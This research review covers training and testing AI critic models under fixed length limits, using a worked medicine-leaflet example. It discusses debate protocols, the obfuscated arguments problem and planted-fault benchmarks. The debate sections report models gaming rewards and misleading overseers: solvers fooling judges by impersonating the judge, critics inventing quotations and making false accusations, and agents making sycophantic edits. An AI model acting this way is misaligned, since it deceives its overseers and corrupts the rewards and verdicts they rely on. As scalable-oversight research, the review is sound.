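To separate the critique's effect from the actor's, the TAISCORE team had the untrained actor revise the same drafts with different feedback:

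| Feedback | Gain from one revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| General advice to improve the text | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| Critique by the untrained 120B model | 1.49 |
| Critique by the 8B critic rewarded when the revision beat the draft | 2.11 |
| Critique by the 8B critic trained with TAISCORE | 2.78 |

About two thirds of the gain with the 120B critic would have happened without any critique. The best critic added 1.81 points to what the actor achieved alone.

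In Yu's study, critiques helped stronger actors less. The RCO critic in the table above raised the utility of revising from 58.7 to 82.6 for Llama 2 7B, the weakest actor, but only from 87.5 to 89.1 for Llama 3 70B, the strongest. The untrained version of the critic lowered Llama 3 70B's utility to 79.4, so that actor would have done better without its critiques.

Comparing critiques of the same draft solves part of the credit problem. Suppose an actor would improve a leaflet by 4 points on its own, by 5 with critique A, and by 4 with critique B. Subtracting the average of 4.5 from the gains with critiques leaves +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which cancels out the 4 points the actor would have gained anyway. RCO's target is also unaffected by this shared gain, because adding the same amount to every critique's utility doesn't change their relative probabilities.

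This weakens one argument for TAISCORE. According to the paper, a reward based only on the revision doesn't show whether the critique caused the improvement. That is true of a single revision, but when the draft and the actor are the same, any average difference between two critiques' results must come from the critiques. Chance still affects the results, but more revisions per critique would reduce its effect. TAISCORE's better results may also have a simpler cause. The reward it was compared with had only three values (better, equal or worse), so if all four revisions beat the draft, they got the same reward and the critic learned nothing from them. TAISCORE has ten values and can still rank the four. A fairer test would score the revisions alone on a ten-point scale.

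The reward also depends on one particular actor, which is a harder problem to fix. Suppose a critic suggests adding the warning to the leaflet and cutting 20 words each from dosing, side effects and history. If a weak actor deletes the whole side effects section instead, the leaflet loses 8 points and a sound critique gets a low reward. TAISCORE doesn't prevent this, because it gives high scores only when the revision improves by following the critique. The critic may learn to ask for simpler changes, which is sensible if it will always work with that actor. But it may also stop mentioning serious faults that the actor can't repair.

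A skilful actor causes the opposite problem. If the critic points out only that the warning is missing and the actor finds the three cuts by itself, the critic gets full credit for a trade it never proposed. Training with such an actor does little to reinforce naming cuts, so the resulting critiques could be much less useful to someone who needs to know what to remove.

### Was the length fixed?

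None of these four methods held the length of the finished work fixed, or charged the critic for what a revision would cost:

| Method | Finished work | How the scoring treated length |
|---|---|---|
| RCO | Dialogue, summaries, answers, solutions and code | Instructions told the judge to ignore it |
| RefCritic | Solutions to maths problems | Only the final answer counted |
| Meng and colleagues' method | Web pages | Only the browser tests counted |
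| TAISCORE | Creative writing and research reports | The judge could mark down "overlong" revisions |

Some of the teams capped the text a model could generate at thousands of tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), far more than a leaflet or an abstract needs. Some writing tasks, like the love poem, had their own limits, which TAISCORE's faithfulness score could take into account.

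The length of a solution doesn't affect whether a mathematical answer is correct, so the gains on GSM8K and AIME are real, though they provide little evidence about trades. The results for summaries and creative writing are harder to interpret, because adding material can improve a text when nothing has to be cut to make room for it.

In one of Yu's examples, the draft was a 14-word summary of how the FBI and the US Department of Justice had challenged President Trump. The RCO critic called it too brief and asked for more context and examples. It also recommended a more concise answer, but its sample sentence had 22 words. The revised summary ran to about 120 words. It was more informative, and no limit ruled it out, but the critic didn't have to consider which details deserved the space.

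Telling a judge to ignore length may not be enough, given how often AI judges pick the longer of two summaries. Even an unbiased judge would reward the wrong critique if the revisions had no word limit. A critic who asks for both the warning and the note on trials leads to a 410-word leaflet worth 67 points. One who asks for the warning and names the three cuts leads to a 300-word leaflet worth 62. Training would favour the first critic, although the second is more useful to a writer with a 300-word limit.

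The actor can learn to write longer texts too. In the TAISCORE project, it learned from whichever revisions the judge preferred, so any preference the judge had for longer texts could carry over into the actor's first drafts.

The five steps for rewarding revisions would work just as well under a fixed limit if revisions over the limit earned nothing. But the published scores come from tasks where revisions could add length, and the best critic on those tasks may not be the best one for a text already at its limit.

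### A ranking that changes with the budget

An experiment in mathematics shows that a limit can change which method performs better. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses critiques to train an actor but does not train the critic. It extends on-policy distillation, in which a small model (the student) writes solutions and a larger one (the teacher) scores them token by token.

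The teacher's scores become unreliable once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher tends to follow the student's reasoning. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, it succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch but only 29% of the time when it continued from late in a student's wrong solution. Even so, 73% to 81% of the errors it pointed out were real.

The new method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher is given the correct answer and criticises the student's wrong solution. The student keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest using the critique. The teacher then scores the rewrite with access to the critique, while the student learns to produce the rewrite without it.

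A student with 1.7 billion parameters trained with CriticOPD averaged 54.65% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 50.08% for ordinary distillation, when each solution could use up to 32,768 tokens. But its solutions averaged 10,200 tokens, about twice the 5,300 for ordinary distillation. When the team counted every solution over a given token budget as wrong, CriticOPD scored lower than ordinary distillation at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and higher at 16,000 and 32,000.

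The benefit of a specific critique also depended on the budget:

| Training method | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 49.99% | 50.08% |
| CriticOPD with general advice instead of a critique | 50.86% | 52.87% |
| CriticOPD | 50.32% | 54.65% |

At 16,000 tokens, general advice did slightly better than a specific critique, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. At 32,000 tokens, the specific critique did 1.78 points better.

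The team reused solutions written under the largest budget, so the students didn't know about the smaller ones. A student trained to finish within 8,000 tokens might have done better at that budget.

These budgets also cover the student's reasoning, so they differ from a limit on the finished work. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, however many tokens the student uses to find it. A writer might likewise think for 10,000 tokens about a 300-word leaflet. More thinking could help the writer find the three small cuts, but the leaflet would still have to fit in 300 words.

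## Debate over an objection and its alternative

A judge who compares a revised leaflet with the original may not notice that a useful sentence is missing. In a debate, two models argue in front of a judge, who may know less than either of them, and each is rewarded for persuading the judge. If the critic's version of the leaflet leaves out the advice on missed doses, the writer has a reason to point that out.

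### The rules of a judged debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides who wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

The judge's instruction might be "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" in such a game. Irving and his co-authors think only experiments can show where this holds.

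Their main example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali as an alternative, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that Bali breaks a fixed limit because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that it doesn't, because an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice is safe only if she opens with the best one, because Bob can beat anything else. She also can't change her answer, so if she opens with Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and she then proposes Hawaii, she still loses because Bali beats Alaska.

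The first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small program, saw only the six pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for a wrong digit. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters chose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage the judges couldn't see.

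In both experiments, the debaters could help the judge just by revealing evidence. A judge who has both versions of a leaflet can already see all the text and mainly needs help noticing what changed and deciding what matters.

### Replying to a nitpick

Suppose a critic objects that the leaflet switches between "medicine" and "drug". The writer can reply, "True, but no patient would take the tablets differently." That reply should settle the debate if the judge has to decide whether the fault matters.

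Irving and colleagues' rules could be a problem here, because a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. That rule suits a proof, which a single false step can invalidate. But every draft has some flaw, so a critic could use the rule to defeat any draft. The judge should therefore decide which version is better rather than whether the draft has a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, changed the rules in this direction after testing debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were each correct but misleading together. The new rules let the opponent argue about which answer is better given everything in the round. A writer facing thirty true nitpicks could use the same rule to argue that the draft is still the better version. Debaters also had to give up a little of their score to choose which point to argue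 next. Barnes and Christiano added this requirement to stop debaters from returning to the same question forever, but it could also discourage nitpicks.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed what a critic learns when its reward depends on winning. They trained one Gemini model both to solve hard maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

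The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. The judge had to decide whether the answer was correct, and most quibbles didn't affect that. Quibbles would probably do better if the judge only had to decide whether a piece of writing had a fault.

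Telling the critic to be fair didn't stop the nitpicking. Because its reward came from votes against the solver, the critic ended up behaving the same way whether it was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws or to make the strongest case against the solver.

Debate still improved the training. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge had no critique and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without a critic it fell as the solver learned to fool the judge, often by adding comments that impersonated the judge.

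### Asking what the critic would cut

A demand for more material calls for a different reply. If the critic says the leaflet needs a warning about other drugs, the writer can ask, "What would you cut?" A critic that has found something less important to cut can answer in a sentence. Otherwise it has to admit that it hasn't, change the subject or make something up.

The judge may still accept a bad answer. "Tighten the history section" sounds reasonable, but it frees only 20 of the 60 words the warning needs. The writer's reply may also be misleading, because a writer who wants to win has a reason to call every sentence in the draft essential.

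A judge who can't check the arguments is easier to mislead. Kenton and colleagues tried a weaker version of their judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply corrected much of this, but made no difference with the normal judge. For a leaflet, a program could check the quotations and the word count, so neither debater would gain by inventing them.

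*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which language models argued for true or false claims, and reports that both were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their answers. A judge who doesn't know how much patients need the storage section may be similarly vulnerable to false claims.

Long arguments can mislead a judge as well. When Kenton's team did not limit the length of critiques, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Like a cap on critique items, a word limit doesn't restrict how much new material the critic asks for.

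### Does the reply change the verdict?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training the debaters. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In consultancy, the comparison format, the strong model argued for its answer unopposed. In debate, the same model also played a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer.

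The researchers measured the judges' verdicts with the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. They also examined how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves:

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judges who checked, consultancy | Judges who checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
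| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. This pattern makes sense, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

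In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only its opening statements. This is evidence against relying on a right of reply, at least when the judge can check the opening criticism. A critic of code, for example, can give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it. But a critic who says only "The leaflet needs a warning" hasn't told the judge what the warning would replace, so the writer has to ask what to cut. It would be simpler to require the critic to include this in the opening statement.

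### Two ways to debate the leaflet

The leaflet debate could take one of two formats. In one, the critic raises an objection and the writer defends the draft. In the other, the critic submits a rival version that stays within the same limit, and the judge chooses between the two texts.

Suppose the judge in the objection format decides whether the fault is real and matters to patients. The judge in the rival format decides which 300-word leaflet is better. A judge who knew what each passage was worth would reach these verdicts:

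| What the critic has in mind | Objection against defence | Draft against rival |
|---|---|---|
| Add the warning and make three small cuts | Critic wins | Critic wins, 62 points to 57 |
| Replace the side effects section with the warning | Critic wins | Writer wins, 57 to 49 |
| Add the note on trials and make three small cuts | Critic wins | Writer wins, 57 to 56 |
| Add the warning but cut nothing | Critic wins | The rival is over the limit, so the draft stands |

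Under the objection format, the judge can't tell good trades from bad ones because the critic never has to state a trade. Asking whether the leaflet "would be better with the warning" would help, since the writer could then argue about the cuts. But the critic could still win without naming any cuts if the judge assumed the leaflet contained some padding.

The rival format obliges the critic to show its trade:

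1. The writer submits the draft.
2. The critic submits a rival version with a short argument for it, or accepts the draft.
3. A program rejects the rival if it is over the limit, and otherwise marks every addition and deletion.
4. The writer argues against the rival, and the critic may answer.
5. The judge chooses a version.

In the second step, the critic should get more reward for accepting the draft than for submitting a bad rival and losing. Otherwise it will always submit a rival, even a bad one. This needs testing, because in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, training with draws did no better than training without a critic.

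The format may still reward a rival that isn't the best available, such as the 60-point leaflet with both the warning and the note. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, the writer couldn't reply with the 62-point version, which adds only the warning. Over many debates, though, training would push the writer to open with that version, since any weaker draft could lose to it.

Showing the judge two texts is also risky. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge compare two maths solutions without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge was choosing partly for reasons other than correctness. A word limit would remove one such reason, length, but the judge could still prefer a more confident or polished leaflet.

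The objection format is better for faults that nobody knows how to fix, because the critic has no rival version to submit. For example, a critic may know that a dose is dangerous without knowing the right one. Developers could use the objection format to decide whether a fault is real and how serious it is, and the rival format whenever a critic claims that another version would be better.

### People and models as judges

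In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges answered questions on ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. For each question, they chose between two rival statements, one true and one false, then read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

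The human experiments had 507 participants, split across five conditions. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead saw a single model argue for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would score 50%. The people who saw debates also started from a lower score, which left more room to improve. Combining several people's judgments worked better. When groups voted after reading the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before reading it.

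Language models had mixed results. These are the scores of six models that the team had not instructed to hold any particular belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
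| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did correct some of its judgments. Most of the models also started out knowing far more than the human judges and had less to gain. The large fall for Gemma, a small open model, is more worrying because cheap judges are attractive for training runs that need millions of verdicts.

For trades, these results are a reason to test each judge before relying on it. A judge that chooses well between two leaflets unaided could choose less well after hearing arguments about them.

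### Looking for agreement instead

The writer and the critic could also try to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where two strong models disagreed and one was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, called the crux, and could adopt each other's answers. A weak judge then read the discussion and answered the question.

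The judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 49.2% after debate, and 57.0% after the two models argued without seeing each other's arguments. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

But the judges contributed very little. The strong models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judges almost always accepted the agreed answer. If both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge didn't catch it. The first answer of the better model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, although a judge may not know in advance which model is better. In another test with one pair of models, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution when the judge was stronger.

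A writer and critic discussing the leaflet might find that their disagreement depends on whether patients need the last 20 words on dosing. If they agree that patients don't, they have settled the trade and left the judge little to decide. But two models with the same blind spot could agree on a bad cut. For example, both may be trained on similar text and share a preference for adding warnings. An opponent rewarded for finding the damage from a cut offers some protection against this, so agreement seems more useful for producing a rival version than for approving it.

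### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate has a more basic problem when the argument is too long to check. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters may know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest example concerns a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater argues that it has none, using two claims:

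- The number has no prime factor below X.
- The number has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. A real argument might have hundreds of steps, almost all of them correct, so checking a few would probably miss the errors. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same to the judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the problem by requiring arguments to be stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its supporting claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. The method rejects even correct arguments if they are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

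*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turned this condition into a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, giving some a higher chance than others, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to decide.

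Suppose Alice's conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If she says that 66 do and her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by checking a single paper at random. If she says that only 50 do, one false claim is enough to make her conclusion wrong, and Bob's chance of finding it could be just one in 50.

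The technical name for the measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is about 4 when Alice counts on 66 papers and 50 when she counts on 50. If the argument has d levels and the sensitivity at each is at most ρ, Bob catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least

1/ρᵈ

With three levels, this is 1 in 64 when ρ is 4 and 1 in 125,000 when ρ is 50. Repeating the debate can make up for the first figure but hardly for the second. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the judge only as a source of answers.

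### Is a judgment about a trade stable?

The answer depends on what the debaters claim. Suppose the writer says that no trade would make room for the warning without making the leaflet worse. If there are 100 possible trades, any one of them could refute the claim, so its sensitivity is 100 and it is very unstable. A critic who says that one particular trade is an improvement needs only that trade to work. This is another advantage of the rival format, which replaces an argument about every possible trade with a comparison of two texts.

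That comparison can still be unstable. Suppose a critic makes twelve small cuts to a long report to fit in a new section, and claims that all are harmless. If one harmful cut would make the rival worse than the draft, the sensitivity is 12, and a judge who checks one cut at random has a one in twelve chance of finding the problem. If the rival would be worse only with four or more harmful cuts, the sensitivity is 3 and the chance is at least one in three. A trade with a large margin is therefore easier to check.

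The leaflet's warning adds 8 points and the three cuts lose 3 in total, so the rival would still win if one cut lost 5 points instead of 1. The note on trials adds 2 points but loses 3, so the verdict would reverse if the note were really worth 4.

Rejecting unstable trades would do less harm than rejecting unstable proofs. A correct proof is valuable even if one error would have ruined it, but rejecting a trade that improves the draft by one point loses only that point. Keeping the draft in close cases is therefore reasonable, unless the estimates are so poor that a large improvement looks small.

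This comparison with the theory has an important limit, because the protocol assumes that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. A judge can check whether a paper supports a claim, but the question "Do these 20 words on dosing matter more than a third of the warning?" may have no agreed answer. Even the scientists who rated criticisms of research papers often disagreed about how significant the criticisms were. Dividing a trade into smaller questions doesn't help much if judges disagree about those too.

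### When both sides are telling the truth

The experiments with language models described here used questions with right answers, and in most of them one side had to be wrong. But in a debate between two imperfect drafts, both sides can be honest. For example, the critic may truthfully say that the rival draft has a warning, while the writer truthfully says that the original draft has fuller dosing instructions. In such a debate, it doesn't matter whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

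Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question has no objective answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal or an inconsistency between sections of a text, but they leave this for later experiments.

Their results should apply best to the factual parts of a trade, such as whether the draft already contains the warning, whether a deleted instruction appears elsewhere and whether patients understand the shorter version. A critic who is better than the judge at finding such facts could help, provided the judge checks them. The results provide much less evidence about whether a judge will weigh the warning correctly against the dosing instructions.

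For questions that involve many considerations, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise them and the other challenge whichever part of the summary seems most mistaken. For the leaflet, the critic would claim that the warning adds 8 points and each cut loses 1. The writer might challenge the figure for cutting side effects, and the judge would then have to consider only that cut.

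Irving and colleagues think this works when the considerations can be added up, but they aren't sure it works otherwise. If the warning refers to side effects that the critic has cut, each figure may look right on its own while the total is wrong. The writer would have to challenge the total rather than any one figure, and the judge would have to read the two passages together.

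## A test and a training reward for critics under a fixed limit

Debate can help a judge choose between two leaflets, but a critic still has to propose a good one. No published test appears to score whether a critic's proposed change would fit the limit on the work, and no published training method appears to reward critics for proposing changes that fit.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* comes closest. During training, its agent has 12 actions to finish a task, including any it took before the critic advised it. The critic's reward depends on whether the agent succeeds, so advice that wastes actions tends to lower it. But the limit applies to the agent's actions, not to the finished work, and the critic doesn't have to say what to give up. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics for coding agents that had 150 steps per task. After step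 100, the system reminded the agent how many steps remained, but the training did not score whether the critic's advice would fit into them. Ghiasvand and colleagues set a word limit, but it applied to the critique itself.

The design below combines planted faults, comparisons at a fixed length and rewards for revisions, which other researchers have tested separately. Nobody has run the combined design, and the leaflet's scores are worked examples, not results.

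### Planting faults in good work

A test of fault-finding can use planted faults, like the bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted for CriticGPT.

Biswas and colleagues planted faults in research papers to build SPECS, a benchmark for their AAAI-26 review system. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 plant one fault at a time in the source files. A program accepted a change only if the original passage was at the location GPT-5.4 gave and the altered files still produced a readable paper, which resulted in 783 altered papers. A judge model counted a fault as found only if the review named that particular fault and the judge could quote the words naming it.

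| What the fault affects | Altered papers | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the claimed contribution) | 153 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Presentation | 173 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Correctness | 144 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Significance | 154 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| All | 783 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

The full system, which examines each paper in several stages, did better on every kind of fault. Two people checked 35 of the planted faults and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should report and 9 were too minor to mention. They disagreed about the other 4. The system may therefore have been right to leave out some of the faults it "missed". The judge was more reliable, since two other people agreed with 39 of the 40 verdicts they checked.

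SPECS measures only recall. The original papers presumably had faults of their own, so a complaint about something other than the fault the model created could be right or wrong. SPECS also doesn't test trades. Some of its evaluation faults are omissions, such as a missing comparison with another method. If the model created the fault by deleting the comparison, it also freed up space, so a critic could ask to restore the comparison without naming a cut.

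*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter standard for finding a fault. Its five datasets contain long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Some answers are correct, and others have errors that experts have identified. A critic gets one score for saying whether an answer is flawed and another for naming the error the expert found. The second score matters because a critic that calls every draft flawed will often be right, but the actor can't use that verdict to repair a draft. One part of the programming dataset contains only arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify its errors.

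### Four kinds of test item

A test for critics under a fixed limit needs drafts that call for different responses. The medicine leaflet can supply an example of each:

| Test item | Leaflet example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| A fault whose repair needs a trade | The original 300-word leaflet, which lacks the warning | Report the fault and name cuts that lose less than the warning adds |
| A draft at its limit that no change improves | The 62-point leaflet, which has the warning | Propose no change |
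| A draft with slack | The original leaflet with a limit of 360 words | Add the warning and cut nothing |
| Requirements that cannot all be met | The publisher wants the warning and all four sections at full length, in 300 words | Say that this takes 360 words, and list what the publisher could relax |

To build an item that needs a trade, researchers can start with a finished text that fills its limit. They remove an important passage and fill the space with less valuable material, such as sentences the writer cut from an earlier draft. The original text proves that a better version fits, and undoing the changes is a trade known to be good. Researchers should spread the filler through the text, because a critic could otherwise learn to spot the one paragraph that doesn't belong.

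Drafts that no change can improve are the hardest to build, since a single good trade disqualifies one. If every passage has a value in points, a program can check every combination. In the 62-point leaflet, even the best way to add the note on trials loses 2 points. For real documents, researchers could keep only the drafts that several skilled editors and strong models have failed to improve. Somebody may still find an improvement later, so researchers should also read a sample of the changes critics propose for these drafts before marking those changes wrong.

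Two test items can share the same text and differ only in the limit, so that one has slack and the other needs a trade. A critic that has learned to name a cut every time will fail the one with slack.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* includes a test of impossible requirements that researchers could copy. The test has 444 tasks, each with a proof that no answer can meet every requirement, and none of the 15 models passed any of them. A solver can supply such proofs and identify the requirements that clash, as *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes for software. With the same method, researchers can check a requirement that has two plausible readings by translating both into exact rules and having the solver look for a case where they differ. "Full length" in the publisher's request could mean every word or only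 every fact, and the request may be possible under the second reading.

The critic should get full marks for reporting the conflict and setting out the options, and none for choosing one without saying so. This is similar to how He and colleagues separated models that mentioned a conflict from those that didn't.

### Four measures

No single score can cover all these items, and a useless critic could do well on almost any one measure:

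| Measure | Calculation | How a useless critic could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | Planted faults the critic names ÷ all planted faults | List every fault it can think of |
| Alternatives that fit | Proposed changes within every limit ÷ all proposed changes | Propose only tiny changes |
| Revision gain over an unassisted revision | Value of the revision made with the critique − value of one made without it | Suggest cuts whose harm the judge overlooks |
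| Drafts rightly left alone | Unimprovable drafts the critic leaves unchanged ÷ all unimprovable drafts | Never propose a change |

The critic must mark the exact words to cut and state how many words the addition needs, so that a program can check whether the alternative fits. It fits if the addition is no longer than the cuts and the slack combined. The critic could understate the addition's length, but the actor would then either exceed the limit or write a poor warning.

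To measure the revision gain, the same actor revises the same draft under the same limit, once with the critique and once without. The two revisions should be within about 10% of each other in length, so the judge has less reason to favour the longer one. Subtracting the unassisted revision's score removes credit for improvements the actor would have made anyway. If the unassisted revision breaks the limit or is worse than the draft, the draft should replace it as the baseline. Otherwise a critique could earn credit just for doing less damage than the actor does alone.

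The critic should also outperform a simple reminder, since otherwise there is no need to train it. *ConflictGuide* (2026) gives an automated research system measurements of competing behaviours, and compares this with telling the system only to "consider trade-offs". For the leaflet, the equivalent would be a one-sentence instruction to the actor to weigh each addition against what it replaces.

A low revision gain can come from a weak actor as well as a weak critic. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes for critics that look at a computer-generated image and tell an editing program what to fix. It paired each of 1,324 images that did not match their descriptions with a correct instruction. The editor repaired 512 of the images with these instructions and 226 with an ordinary critic's. Better criticism could therefore have more than doubled the repairs,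 but 812 images stayed wrong even with correct instructions. The known good trades make the same check possible here. If the actor can't improve the leaflet when told exactly which words to cut, its failures are little evidence of the critic's quality.

Measuring how often a critic leaves good drafts alone can reverse a ranking based on faults found. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, tested AI reviewers on pairs of papers, one with a planted issue and one without:

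| Reviewer | Planted issues found | Clean papers with a false concern |
|---|---|---|
| Checks its existing criticisms before looking for more | 95.8% | 3.3% |
| Uses about as much computation to keep generating criticisms | 96.7% | 10.8% |

The second reviewer found slightly more issues but raised false concerns roughly three times as often. Such concerns can do damage if the actor believes them. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard coding agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model.

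A critic still passes if it correctly reports that the 62-point leaflet lacks a note on the trials, as long as it doesn't propose adding the note.

### The reward

The reward for a critique c is

R(c) = 0 if the revision breaks a limit

R(c) = V(y_c) − V(y_u) otherwise

Here y_c is the revision made with the critique, y_u is the revision made without it, and V is the value of the whole text. Suppose the actor, working alone, leaves the leaflet at 57 points. Four critiques would then score as follows:

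| Critique | What the actor does | Words | Value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add interactions with other drugs | Replaces the side effects section | 280 | 49 | −8 |
| Add the warning and keep everything else | Adds the warning without cutting | 360 | Not judged | 0 |
| Add the warning and drop the history section | Follows the critique | 290 | 60 | +3 |
| Add the warning and cut 20 words each from dosing, side effects and history | Follows the critique | 300 | 62 | +5 |

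All four critiques identify the same fault, so all four get full marks for finding it. This score has to be separate from any score for the revision, because the vague critique identified a real and important fault even though the revision went badly.

The −8 depends partly on luck. If the actor made five separate revisions after the vague critique, it might replace the side effects section twice, drop the history once, drop the storage section once and find the three small cuts once. The rewards would be −8, −8, +3, +2 and +5, an average of −1.2. The critique that names the three cuts would get +5 every time the actor followed it. Averaging over several revisions therefore rewards the critic for naming the trade, unless the actor reliably finds good cuts by itself.

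Negative rewards are useful too. *ReCrit* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the final answer treats a wrong answer that stays wrong the same as a right answer that the model abandons after criticism. Subtracting the score of the unassisted revision separates the two cases, because a critic then gets a negative reward for spoiling a good leaflet but not for failing to improve a bad one.

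The zero for breaking the limit has a precedent in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, which counted maths solutions over a token budget as wrong, though only when testing the models. Zero also makes sense for an overlong leaflet, since the publisher would reject it and keep the draft. But a critic that expects its trade to do harm can avoid a negative reward by asking for so much that the revision breaks the limit. Honestly answering "none found" also earns zero, so a small penalty for breaking the limit would make the honest answer the better choice.

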